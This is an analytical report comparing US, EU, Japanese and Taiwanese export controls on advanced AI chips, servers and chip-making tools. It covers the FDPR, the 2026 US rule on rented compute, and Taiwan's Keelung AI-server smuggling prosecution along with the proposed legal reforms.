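For a year, until the 2026 update, the EU entries based on TPP did not cover the A100 and the L40S, both of which the United States had restricted by 2023. The two lists still differ on gaming cards. The United States controls chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more whatever market they were designed for, while the EU does so only from 6,000. The RTX 4090 falls between the two figures and is not a data-center product, so it is only on the US list. Its successor, the RTX 5090, is on both.

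Two other groups of chips are on the US list but not the EU's. The first is the mid-range data-center chips in paragraph 3A090.b, such as the A30, whose density is too low for the EU entry. The second is chips with a TPP between 4,800 and 6,000 and a density below 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 5,000 on a die of the maximum size, 858 square millimeters, would have a density of 5.83.

The United States also controls high-bandwidth memory under 3A090.c when it is sold separately, but the EU's 2025 electronics entries in the 500 series include no memory, and National Law Review mentions none among the 2026 additions. A member state could control such memory on its own by adding it to a national list under Article 9 of the regulation, and Article 10 lets other member states require a license for items on that list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control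 lists* (2026) explains.

The EU control covers more destinations than the American one, because a listed item needs an authorization for every destination outside the EU. Exporters can generally use a standing authorization, called EU001, for nine destinations, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not Taiwan. A Dutch company would therefore need a Dutch license to send an H100 server to an ordinary Taiwanese buyer, while an American company would normally not need a US one.

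### Japan's entries

Japan does not use the EU and US codes, so an exporter cannot look up the Japanese counterpart of 4A090 by its number. A cabinet order, the Export Trade Control Order, lists types of goods in numbered items, with electronics in item 7 and computers in item 8. The exporter also has to read a ministerial ordinance, which sets the technical thresholds, and a notice from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which explains the terms.

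As a Wassenaar member, Japan has agreed to control computers above the common APP limit. On that basis, servers with eight linked H100s, H200s or B200s need a Japanese license, while a B300 server needs one only if it meets some other test.

TPP could provide that test. A correction to METI's November 2025 notice defines the term for item 7, which covers electronics, with the same formula as the EU's, presumably because an entry there uses it. But the definition does not set a threshold, which is a matter for the ordinance, and it applies to chips and other electronics, while a complete server is a computer and belongs in item 8.

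Japan's other recent changes suggest that its threshold is at or near the EU's 6,000. On November 14, 2025, the day the EU published its new annex, Japan issued a revision of its own list. METI's *外為法関連の制度改正について* (2025) lists three additions: machines for making peptides, powders of certain heat-resistant metals and alloys, and modules containing reprogrammable chips. All three are also new entries in the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The EU gave the powders and modules codes in the 500s, so Japan and the EU were evidently adding some of the same items outside the Wassenaar consensus. If Japan adopted the chip threshold in the same way, the B300 exceeds it ten times over.

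The entry for modules took effect on February 14, 2026, and applies to all destinations. METI's announcement of the cabinet decision lists it as 7(10-2), covering modules, assemblies or equipment with built-in field-programmable logic devices, which are chips whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture. Some companies use these chips to run AI models, and armed forces use them in radar and communications.

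The EU counterpart, 3A502.i, is an example of such a control. It applies to equipment whose programmable chips have a total of at least 1.8 million inputs to their lookup tables, the small blocks of memory that determine what each circuit does. A board with two chips reaches that level if each chip has 150,000 six-input tables. A server that relies on large programmable chips for its computing power could easily exceed it, but a typical Nvidia server would not, because it uses programmable chips only for minor tasks such as monitoring the hardware. The February 2026 rule therefore adds a category of equipment to Japan's list but has little effect on graphics processors.

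Japan revises its control list fairly quickly. CISTEC's *２０２５年度定例のリスト改正等について* (2025), a commentary from a Japanese center for export-control information, gives the dates. The public could comment from September 4 to October 3, the cabinet approved the order on November 11, and the ministry published the revision three days later. Exporters then had three months to prepare instead of the usual two, apparently because the shorter period would have ended over the New Year holidays. Japan had already revised the list that May. METI said the May changes were only partly based on agreements at Wassenaar and similar bodies, and also cited Japan's duty as a responsible holder of technology.

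### Taiwan's list

Taiwan has based its dual-use list on the EU's since 2009 and kept the EU's numbering. This makes the two lists easy to compare, but the numbering can mislead anyone who starts from the American codes. The American entry for AI servers is 4A090 and the EU's is 4A507, so Taiwan's list would not contain a 4A090 even if the government copied the EU's controls on AI servers in full. The numbers that the American and EU lists share, such as 3A001 and 4A003, mostly come from the international regimes.

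Taiwan's list and the EU's do not change at the same time. Taiwan last revised its list in February 2026, making 18 additions, three months after the EU had listed AI chips and servers. Taiwan tightened other controls on advanced technology that February but had evidently not adopted the EU's entries 3A501.a.16 and 4A507, because in October its government was still only planning to add AI servers and cutting-edge chips. Taiwan follows the EU list voluntarily, so officials can leave out an entry or adopt it later.

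Taiwan's controls on AI servers therefore rest on 4A003. If its entry has the EU's wording, servers with eight linked H100s, H200s or B200s are strategic high-tech commodities and need a permit. These servers exceed the speed limit whether Taiwan uses the current 70 WT or the earlier 29 WT. A B300 server exceeds neither limit, so its speed does not bring it under the entry.

This conclusion follows from the formula, but exporters and customs officers may not apply it consistently. To apply 4A003 to a shipment of H100 servers, an official would need to know how the chips are connected and their 64-bit speed, which buyers of AI servers seldom ask about. Under a TPP entry like the EU's, the official would only need to identify one listed chip.

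Taiwan's coverage also shrinks as Nvidia's products change, even if nobody amends the list. When H100 servers were the most advanced on the market, an entry written for scientific supercomputers happened to include them. The B300 server, the fastest in the comparison, is the only one that doesn't need a Taiwanese permit.

### Hardware against lists

The table is based on the assumptions that NVLink joins the eight chips in each server and that Taiwan's version of 4A003 matches the EU's. The EU column reflects the rules in force since November 20, 2026. In the Japanese column, "probably" means that the answer depends on a threshold at or near the EU's.

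| Hardware | United States | EU, including the Netherlands | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, B200 or B300 chip | Yes, 3A090.a | Yes, 3A501.a.16 | Probably, under item 7 | No |
| Server with eight H100s, H200s or B200s | Yes, 4A090.a | Yes, 4A507 and 4A003 | Yes, under the common APP limit | Yes, 4A003 |
| Server with eight B300s | Yes, 4A090.a | Yes, 4A507 | Probably, if the TPP control extends to computers | No |
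| Server with eight H20s | No | No | Probably not | No |

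## If US law reaches chips made abroad, why does a gap in an ally's list matter?

Nearly every advanced chip depends on American technology, and US export law covers such chips wherever they are. A company that ships a server with eight B300s from Taiwan to China without a US license therefore breaks US law, even though the server's speed does not put it on Taiwan's own list.

US law does reach AI chips and servers made abroad, but enforcing it depends on officials in the country where the goods are. It only partly covers chip-making tools made abroad, because the United States exempts exporters in Japan and the Netherlands from some of its tool controls and leaves those exports to the Japanese and Dutch governments.

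### How a Taiwanese-made chip comes under US law

A foreign-made product can come under US export law because of its contents or because of the technology used to make it.

The *de minimis* rule concerns contents. It exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts and software. Exporters calculate the share with a formula that CustomsMobile reproduces from the regulations:

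US share (%) = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made product × 100

Content counts as controlled if it would need a US license to go to the same destination by itself. The usual limit on controlled content is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and a product at or below that limit stays outside US law unless another rule applies.

The B300 would probably fall below that limit. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and most of its memory comes from South Korea. If a chip sold for $40,000 and contained $1,000 of controlled American parts and software, its US share would be 2.5 percent.

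The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) concerns technology. BIS has written several versions of it, each for a particular combination of products, technology and destinations or buyers. The version for advanced computing has three conditions, and the B300 meets them all:

1. *The product is on the US list.* The B300 falls under 3A090.a.
2. *The product comes from US technology.* It must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant where at least one essential machine is. Nvidia's American design is enough. A chip designed entirely in Taiwan would still qualify, because TSMC's production lines include American machines.
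3. *The destination is covered.* This version of the rule now applies to every destination.

The third condition used to be narrower. From October 2023 the rule covered chips going to certain groups of countries, plus chips going anywhere for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The law-firm alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that the rule applied even if a Chinese company only took part in the deal, for example as purchaser or intermediary. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made the scope worldwide. BIS kept the worldwide scope when it rescinded most of that rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

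A Taiwanese supplier normally doesn't need a US license to send a B300 to a Japanese company. But the chip is still subject to US law, so the Japanese company needs a US license to resell it to China. According to National Law Review (2026), a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to US law stays subject to it when built into a foreign-made board or server.

### How a Taiwanese-made tool comes under US law

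In December 2024 BIS issued two more versions of the FDPR, for chip-making tools. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) explains that the agency had found Chinese companies were still buying tools made outside the United States with American technology.

The first covers certain advanced tools, including some etching, deposition and lithography machines, when the exporter knows they are going to China, Macau or another destination under an arms embargo. The second covers most other listed tools, but only in deals involving companies that BIS has marked with "Footnote 5" on its Entity List. BIS connects these companies with China's efforts to make advanced chips.

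Suppose a Taiwanese company builds an etching machine in Taiwan, of a type covered by the first rule, and a factory in Shanghai orders it. The machine is subject to US law if any of the following is true:

- the company used certain US technology or software to make it;
- the company's plant contains essential equipment derived from US technology;
- the machine contains a part, such as a chip, from a plant with such equipment.

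The last condition is the hardest to avoid. An etching machine needs chips to control it, and chipmakers almost everywhere use American equipment. A chip counts even if its manufacturer used American equipment only to test or package it, because BIS treats both steps as production. BIS therefore added a warning, Red Flag 26, to its compliance guidance. An exporter whose tool contains even one chip must treat the chip as a sign that the rule applies and resolve the question before shipping. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the two rules reach virtually every chip-making tool in the world.

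BIS changed the de minimis rule at the same time. If the machine costs $5 million and contains $200,000 of controlled American parts, its US share is 4 percent, far below the usual limit. But the limit is now zero for such machines if they contain a US-origin chip from the electronics, computer or telecommunications categories of the US list. A controller chip worth a few dollars can therefore bring the whole machine under US export rules.

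Under the first rule, the Taiwanese company needs a US license to send its machine to Shanghai.

### The same tool, shipped from Japan

That rule would not require a company in Japan to get a license to send an identical Japanese-made machine to the same factory. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists 33 countries whose exporters are exempt, including Japan and the Netherlands but not Taiwan or South Korea. The list was the same a year later, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024).

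The exemption does not apply to exporters with a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. It also covers only tools that are subject to US law through the new FDPR or the matching de minimis rule, so a Japanese company still needs a license to resell an American-made machine to China. Other US controls can still apply, such as the one on American engineers who support advanced Chinese chip factories.

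BIS said it chose the exempt countries because their governments belong to international export-control regimes and have the authority to control the most important tools. A government can meet both conditions without having used that authority. If the Dutch list omits a tool that the American list includes, a Dutch company may be able to ship it to China without a license from either government. Membership can't be the whole explanation, since South Korea belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and is not exempt.

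The first rule also exempts exporters in any country that has "implemented equivalent controls" for the tools in question. If Taiwan closed the gaps in its tool list, its toolmakers might therefore no longer need an American license, though they would then need a Taiwanese one.

Under the second rule, for Footnote 5 companies, whether an exporter needs a US license also depends on where it is headquartered. A Taiwanese company shipping from Taiwan needs a license for most of the tools the rule covers. A Japanese company shipping from a plant in Taiwan or Malaysia needs one only for tools in entry 3B993, which includes some deep ultraviolet lithography machines. If it ships from Japan, it does not need one under this rule.

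License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which BIS created in September 2024, depends more directly on what allies have done. That month BIS added entries for quantum computers, some chip-making equipment and other new technology, with license requirements that apply even to exports to allies. The exception lifts those requirements for countries that have what BIS calls "equivalent technical controls" on the same items. BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) shows which countries qualify for each entry. In December 2024 the Netherlands qualified for all 26 entries. Japan qualified for 14, some only in part. The 14 included quantum computers and certain etching machines, but not metal 3D printers or cryogenic cooling systems. Taiwan did not qualify for any.

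Neither the country list nor the IEC table includes AI chips or servers.

| US rule | Japan | Netherlands | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers (3A090, 4A090) | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption |
| Advanced foreign-made tools to China | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt without equivalent controls |
| Other foreign-made tools to Footnote 5 companies | Exempt if shipped from Japan | Exempt if shipped from the Netherlands | License for most of them |
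| License Exception IEC, December 2024 | 14 of 26 entries | All 26 entries | None |

BIS can make an exemption depend on an actual listing, as an older de minimis rule does. The rule sets the limit on US content at zero for certain immersion lithography machines bound for advanced chip production, unless the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. A footnote in BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* (2025) records that Japan added such machines to its list on July 23, 2023, for all destinations.

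### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

The controls on chips and tools apply mainly when goods are transferred. US rules kept Chinese companies from buying top AI chips, so by the mid-2020s these companies were renting computing power in data centers abroad, which the rules did not clearly prohibit. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

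The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires suppliers to get a license if a data center gives such companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 60,000, so the limit is 200 chips, which three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would exceed.

A supplier needs the license if it knows, or has reason to know, that the data center will do this. To show that it didn't know, the supplier has to get information about how the data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew, according to Holland & Knight. Indirect access also counts, so a data center could exceed the limit by renting chips to a Singaporean company that uses them to train a model for a Chinese one.

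The license requirement continues to apply after the chips are delivered. If a data center serves only European customers when its chips arrive and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get a license, even though the chips stay where they are. Data centers that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to get a license. Those that don't get one face what the rule calls "future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if the company files a report.

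The rule added five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, to the license requirement. When BIS reviews applications for these countries, it will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review. The exception for American-owned companies there applies only if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and the quantity.

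Under a separate new requirement, chip factories and packaging companies need a license to send a data-center AI chip to any country, even a friendly one, if BIS has not approved the chip's designer and the designer does not qualify as authorized. They have narrower options for showing that a chip is too weak to fall under 3A090.a if the designer or its parent company is in China, one of the five added countries or certain others. Factories have to check both locations, because a designer in Taiwan may have a parent company in Malaysia.

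Lawyers disagree with BIS about how much of this is new. BIS says that its 2023 controls on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China already covered a data center if a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of its computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS has told companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the regulations. BIS had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. A data-center operator that challenges the rule in court could cite both facts.

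### Who can stop a shipment?

US law works well against large companies such as TSMC and the big Taiwanese server makers, because they depend on American customers, software and equipment, and the threat of losing them is a strong reason to comply. This also explains why Taiwan's economics ministry can expect the American customer to apply for the license when a US rule covers the order.

Smugglers have much less to lose. A new trading company could buy B300 servers in Taiwan or Japan, where the sale normally doesn't need a US license, and declare them for export to China. BIS might not know the company exists. Customs officers at the port are in the best position to stop the servers, but they enforce their own country's law. If the servers aren't on that country's control list and the buyer isn't on its entity list, the lack of a US license doesn't by itself give the officers grounds to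 hold the shipment.

Allied prosecutors also cannot charge anyone under the US regulations, so they need an offense in domestic law, such as falsifying documents. Prosecutors in Taiwan's Keelung AI-server case brought no export charge. The United States can prosecute under its own law, but it first has to get hold of the suspect and the evidence. Extradition treaties usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so a missing entry on an ally's list can block extradition as well as a local prosecution. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan.

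American officials also need permission to inspect goods abroad. In an end-use check, they visit a foreign buyer to see whether the product is where the exporter said it would be. If a foreign government prevents these checks, the US can tighten restrictions on the companies concerned, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. Tighter restrictions can prevent later sales but do not recover servers that have already disappeared.

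The November 2026 rule increases this dependence on other governments. When a data center in Osaka starts renting its chips to a Chinese company, customs officers have nothing to inspect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to rely on suppliers' records, operators' reports and the Japanese authorities' willingness to investigate. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status for the country in the US export-control system. BIS would have little need for such threats if it could enforce the rule alone. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would put similar pressure on allies over chip-making tools.

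Cooperation can also be voluntary. In a trade agreement signed in February 2026, Taiwan and the United States promised to work more closely on export controls. 聯合新聞網 reported that, after the November rule, Taiwan's economics ministry said it would keep discussing control methods with Washington to stop illegal transshipment.

A new list entry would give Taiwanese officials a legal basis to act, but they would still have to use it. Allen and Goldston consider legal authority, enforcement capacity and willingness to act all essential to effective controls. An entry for AI servers would achieve little if customs officers could not recognize the servers, or if prosecutors treated the offense as minor.

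### When production moves: Japan's 2019 controls

An ally's list also normally covers only goods that leave that ally's territory, a weakness the FDPR was meant to overcome. Japan's dispute with South Korea is an example of this weakness.

In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on exports to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching and cleaning; photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a material for displays. Exporters had been able to use one license for many shipments, but now they had to apply for each contract separately. Japan said it was concerned about how South Korea managed sensitive goods. South Korea saw the measure as retaliation for court rulings on wartime forced labor.

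Japan's controls did not stop South Korean chip production, although Japanese companies dominated the supply of all three materials. The controls covered the materials and the technology for making them, but not products from plants that Japanese companies already had abroad. Samsung reportedly turned to Belgium, where a joint venture of the Japanese company JSR made photoresists. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, another Japanese supplier, expanded production at its plant in South Korea. South Korean companies also began to make more of their own hydrogen fluoride, and imports of it from Japan fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2020. Japan lifted the special controls in March 2023.

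The comparison with AI hardware is imperfect. Japan kept approving many exports and never announced a ban. An advanced chip factory also takes years to build, so TSMC could not quickly move production to avoid a Taiwanese control on chips. Server assembly is much easier to move, and Taiwanese companies already do it in Mexico and elsewhere. If Taiwan added AI servers to its list, the entry would cover a B300 server leaving a Taiwanese port, but not one that a Taiwanese company assembled in Mexico and shipped from there. The FDPR would cover both, but Mexican officials would have to stop the second.

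## Why did Taiwan's AI-server smuggling case contain no export charge?

In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people over a scheme that allegedly delivered 74 servers with Nvidia B300 chips to China. Eight are charged with breach of trust and forging documents, and the ninth is charged in a related case about money taken from a distributor. None is charged with illegal export, because Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act had no offense that fitted the case. A B300 server's speed did not put it on Taiwan's control list, and exporting most listed goods to China without a permit leads to an administrative penalty, not a criminal sentence. Taiwan would have had to change both rules to be sure of a criminal export charge.

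### What the prosecutors allege

The case surfaced on May 20, 2026, when the coast guard's Keelung investigation unit caught a technology company suspected of smuggling high-end Super Micro servers to China, according to 台灣大紀元's *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口* (2026). Super Micro, an American company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Those arrested in the investigation included two people who worked for Super Micro in Taiwan.

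Prosecutors announced the indictment on August 24. They allege that the group ordered 130 B300 servers from Super Micro and pretended that a rented server facility in Taiwan would house them. The Taipei Times reported that false end-user documents supported this story. The location mattered because company staff must inspect the customer's site when an order exceeds eight such servers, according to a prosecution document cited in the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Prosecutors call an Nvidia manager, identified only as Chang, the "key figure" who authorized the release of the chips. They also say some defendants set up a company in Japan and some created fake websites.

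The 130 servers took four paths:

| Path | Servers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 | Reached China |
| Directly to China | 16 | Reached China |
| Through Japan, then Hong Kong | 8 | Reached China |
| Toward a company in Japan | 56 | Stopped by Taiwanese customs |

Servers of this type usually hold eight chips, so the 74 that arrived would contain 592 B300s. Customs officers stopped the last group after noticing irregularities. A false declaration can justify holding a shipment even if the goods are not on a control list. But 16 servers went straight from Taiwan to China, without passing through a third country to hide the destination.

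Prosecutors are seeking five-year sentences, the maximum, for four defendants, including Chang, though the allegations have not yet been tested in court. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said the two employees no longer worked for the company and that its own cooperation had led to their arrests.

### Why breach of trust?

Breach of trust in Taiwan means harming someone whose affairs one manages, such as an employer, so the companies are the injured parties under this charge. Prosecutors said the defendants knew that Nvidia and Super Micro had "rigorous internal control procedures", and accused them of raising the companies' compliance costs and damaging Taiwan's reputation.

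This approach works only if someone deceived a company or falsified a document. Suppose the owner of a small trading firm buys B300 servers, makes no promise about where they will go, and sells them to a Chinese customer with accurate export papers. The owner has no employer to deceive and has forged nothing. Taiwanese officials warn potential sellers that such a sale may break US rules, as The Straits Times reported in October, but a Taiwanese prosecutor would have little basis for a charge.

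Prosecutors are seeking five years for four of the defendants on the substitute charges, the same as the maximum for a criminal export violation under the Foreign Trade Act. The lack of an export charge mainly changed what prosecutors had to prove.

### When an export violation is a crime

Article 13 of Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) to any destination. It authorizes the Ministry of Economic Affairs to announce which goods count as SHTC and which destinations are "restricted areas". The penalty for exporting without a permit depends on whether the goods go to a restricted area.

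Article 27 provides for up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million (roughly $100,000), or both, for someone who without permission:

- exports SHTC to a restricted area;
- diverts SHTC to a restricted area before they reach Taiwan, after obtaining a Taiwanese import certificate for them;
- imports SHTC and then changes their declared use or user, so that they serve to make or develop nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, missiles or similar arms.

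If an employee commits one of these crimes at work, the company can also be fined.

An unlicensed export to any other destination is an administrative offense, so prosecutors cannot bring a criminal charge for it. Under Article 27-2, in the Ministry of Economic Affairs (2019) version of the act, the trade agency can fine the company NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, suspend its right to trade for one month to one year, or cancel its registration as an exporter.

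Taiwan classifies Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria as restricted areas, according to a March 2026 report in the Taipei Times. China is also on the official list, but only for 12 types of semiconductor wafer-processing equipment, according to Public Television Service's *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (2026). For all other goods, Taiwanese law treats an unlicensed shipment to China the same as one to an unrestricted country.

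This arrangement dates from a relaxation under President Ma Ying-jeou (in office 2008–2016). China had been a restricted area for all SHTC. In May 2012, *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012) reported that the economics ministry had drafted a revision to make China an ordinary destination except for certain machines, including lithography equipment, etching machines, ion implanters and chemical mechanical polishers, which smooth wafer surfaces. The ministry kept the criminal penalty for the machines a Chinese competitor would need to make chips but dropped it for chips, at a time when today's kind of AI server did not exist.

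In 2026, a Taiwanese company commits a crime if it sends a listed etching machine to China without a permit, but not if it sends a server with eight H100s. This looks odd, since the formula for 64-bit computing speed probably puts that server on Taiwan's list too.

Prosecutors do use the criminal clause when the facts fit it. They charged GigaIPC, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese computer maker Gigabyte, over exports by a sales manager who could approve and ship orders of up to 100 units on her own. Taiwan's High Court (臺灣高等法院) found that the company had a duty to train its employees and check their exports, and dismissed appeals from both the company and the prosecutors.

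### Could the rule for suspicious buyers have filled the gap?

Taiwan can also require a permit for goods not on its list. Under a 2022 notice, strategic high-tech commodities include any product whose end use or end user may be connected with making or developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, missiles or similar arms.

The notice can cover commercial AI servers because it defines "may be connected" by the circumstances of the sale, and any one of them is enough. They include a buyer on Taiwan's entity list, a buyer with almost no business history, a purchasing agent who will not name the end user, a freight forwarder as the final recipient, an unusual shipping route, and any other abnormal circumstance.

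Several of the facts alleged in Keelung resemble items on this list. If a newly created company in Japan was buying dozens of top-end servers, an official could have argued that the servers had become SHTC and needed a permit, even though their speed kept them off the main list. That argument could be challenged, because the buyers may have had no connection with weapons, and a defendant could say that the notice's reading of "may" is too broad.

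Even if the argument had succeeded, no one would have gone to prison over the 16 servers that went straight to China. China was not a restricted area for them, so the violation would have been administrative. Sending the same servers to Iran without a permit could have led to a criminal charge. Lai Chung-chiang, convener of the Taiwan Economic Democracy Union, a Taipei think tank, similarly said in March that an unlicensed sale of chips to China was a crime only with proof that the seller knowingly intended them for weapons development.

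### Would fixing one fault have been enough?

The table shows how each possible change would apply to a B300 server shipped directly to China without a Taiwanese permit. It assumes that the bill's list, which the ministry would write, includes AI servers.

| Change to Taiwanese rules | Consequence under export law |
|---|---|
| None | None, unless the rule for suspicious buyers applies; then an administrative penalty |
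| Add AI servers to the list | Administrative penalty |
| Make China a restricted area for all SHTC | None, unless the rule for suspicious buyers applies; then up to five years in prison |
| Make both changes | Up to five years in prison |
| Pass the lawmakers' 2026 bill | Up to ten years in prison |

Listing the servers would have helped customs officers most. Each of the 130 would have needed a permit, including those bound for Indonesia and Japan, and the exporter would have had to give the government an assurance about their end use. An officer who found no permit could have stopped the shipment without first detecting a forgery. The smugglers might have forged an assurance too, but that would have meant deceiving the government as well as Nvidia.

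Existing regulations from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs would add another check for servers imported into Taiwan. If the country they came from requires approval for re-export, the Taiwanese exporter must submit that approval with the permit application. Taiwan could therefore have refused a permit for a B300 server imported from the United States if the exporter lacked the required US license. The rule does not cover servers assembled in Taiwan.

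A listing alone would do much less to punish smugglers. At an illustrative price of $40,000 per chip, the eight chips in one server cost $320,000, about three times the maximum fine of NT$3 million. Suspending a company's right to trade would hurt an established exporter, but someone who set up a company for a single deal could abandon that company.

Changing China's status alone would have made it a crime to ship H100 servers there without a permit, provided those servers are already on the list. It would not have settled the Keelung case, which involved B300s. The change would also have covered goods passing through Taiwan, because Article 13 bars designated SHTC bound for a restricted area from passing through a Taiwanese port or free-trade zone without permission and allows customs to detain them.

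With both changes, the 16 direct shipments would be straightforward to prosecute, but the 58 that traveled through other countries would be harder. The first stops, Indonesia and Japan, are not restricted areas, so a defendant could claim to have exported the servers there without knowing of a later sale. Prosecutors would need messages, payments or contracts to show that China was the intended destination from the start.

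### What Taiwan promised the United States

The United States and Taiwan signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on February 12, 2026, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). The agreement lowers tariffs and contains security commitments. Its formal parties are the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), which stand in for the two governments because they have no diplomatic relations.

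Article 5.2 of AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* addresses both faults. Paragraph 2 obliges Taiwan to adopt "additional regulatory measures to prevent diversions of advanced semiconductors and related equipment", machine tools and "advanced computing items" to certain countries. The agreement takes its list of countries from an American defense-procurement law, which names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Adding AI servers to its control list would be an obvious way for Taiwan to comply.

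Paragraph 4 requires Taiwan to set up mechanisms for "both administrative and criminal enforcement actions" against export-control violations and smuggling. If fines remained the only penalty for sending AI servers to China, Taiwan would struggle to argue that it had met this commitment.

Two other paragraphs go further than the Keelung case requires. In paragraph 5, Taiwan promises legal reforms that would allow "catch-all export controls for national security purposes" beyond weapons of mass destruction, so officials could require a permit for an unlisted server without connecting it to a weapons program. The reforms would also allow controls on intangible technology, such as designs sent by email.

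Under paragraph 3, Taiwan "shall align its export control rules" with American ones, "particularly with respect to the U.S. Foreign Direct Product Rule" on semiconductors. The text does not explain how Taiwan would align with a rule about foreign-made goods. Taiwan could simply require a permit whenever goods covered by the American rule leave its territory. On a more ambitious reading, it would control goods that Taiwanese companies make abroad, such as servers assembled in Mexico.

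The agreement gives Taiwan six months after it takes effect to accept American approvals for medical devices, but sets no deadline for the export-control measures. The US also decides how to reward Taiwan for carrying them out. It will consider Taiwan's performance when granting tariff exceptions, and "may take such cooperation into account" when applying its own export controls. That could matter to Taiwanese toolmakers, which lack the exemptions from US rules that their Japanese and Dutch competitors have.

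Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, considers these provisions unprecedented in American trade agreements. In *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*, Lin argues that cooperation used to depend largely on one company, TSMC, following American rules, and that the agreement makes both governments responsible for enforcement. Lin sees Taiwan's promise to prevent diversion less as a concession than as recognition of a weakness that Taiwan is well placed to fix. The Keelung indictment supports the point about diversion, since prosecutors say private compliance checks failed in that case.

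None of the commitments was binding by late November 2026. The agreement takes effect only after each side notifies the other that it has completed its domestic procedures, and Taiwan's cabinet had not yet sent the text to the legislature.

### Listing by ministerial notice

Article 13 already lets the economics ministry add AI servers and chips to the list and make China a restricted area for them, both by public notice. The maximum five-year prison term in Article 27 would then apply without any change to the statute. The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, apparently had this route in mind when describing the plan in October. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* gave the same maximum sentence.

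The ministry has still moved slowly. In March, after American prosecutors had charged three people in a separate Super Micro case, the Taiwan Economic Democracy Union called for China to become a restricted area. In June the press reported that the government was considering a control on AI chips above a certain computing power. TechNews 科技新報's *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴* (2026) reports that Kung said on June 17 that the ministry had begun changing the relevant laws but needed agreement from the bodies responsible for national security, science and finance. 聯合新聞網 reported that by September 3 the ministry was largely ready and waiting for the national security agencies, which were coordinating the plan.

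On November 2 the ministry confirmed that it was preparing controls on high-end chips and other goods under its existing powers. According to 聯合新聞網, officials said chips and advanced computing would come first, and machine tools would reportedly follow in a later round. The ministry's November 17 response to the new American rule on rented computing power gave no date for a Taiwanese entry.

Lin supports using a notice. At a legislative hearing on November 2, Lin said that Taiwan's list lacked a counterpart to the American chip entry 3A090 and that the ministry could add one under its existing authority. This contradicts some news reports that advanced chips are already SHTC, but it fits Kung's plan to add them. Other speakers pointed out that a ministry can revise a notice faster than a legislature can amend a statute, which is an advantage when chips change every year.

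A notice may not be enough to control software and technology. According to 聯合新聞網, Lin told the hearing that the act did not properly cover them, and that the ministry had in practice controlled them through the international lists, perhaps exceeding its authority. A company fined for emailing a design could therefore challenge the penalty in court. The trade agreement's promise to control intangible technology is a reason to amend the act as well.

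### The lawmakers' bill

Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the governing Democratic Progressive Party, and the Taiwan Economic Democracy Union announced a bill on June 26. They criticized four successive heads of the trade agency since 2016 for leaving the loophole open, as Newtalk's *綠委偕民團再批經部未處理晶片走私制度漏洞* (2026) reported. The party has held the presidency throughout that period, so its own governments kept the arrangement made under Ma.

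The bill would add two articles to the Foreign Trade Act. Article 13-2 would require permission to export specific integrated circuits, and key materials, components and manufacturing equipment for semiconductor wafers, to mainland China. The ministry would publish the detailed list of controlled items, along with a list of countries, companies and people that help evade the controls under Chinese direction or for China's benefit.

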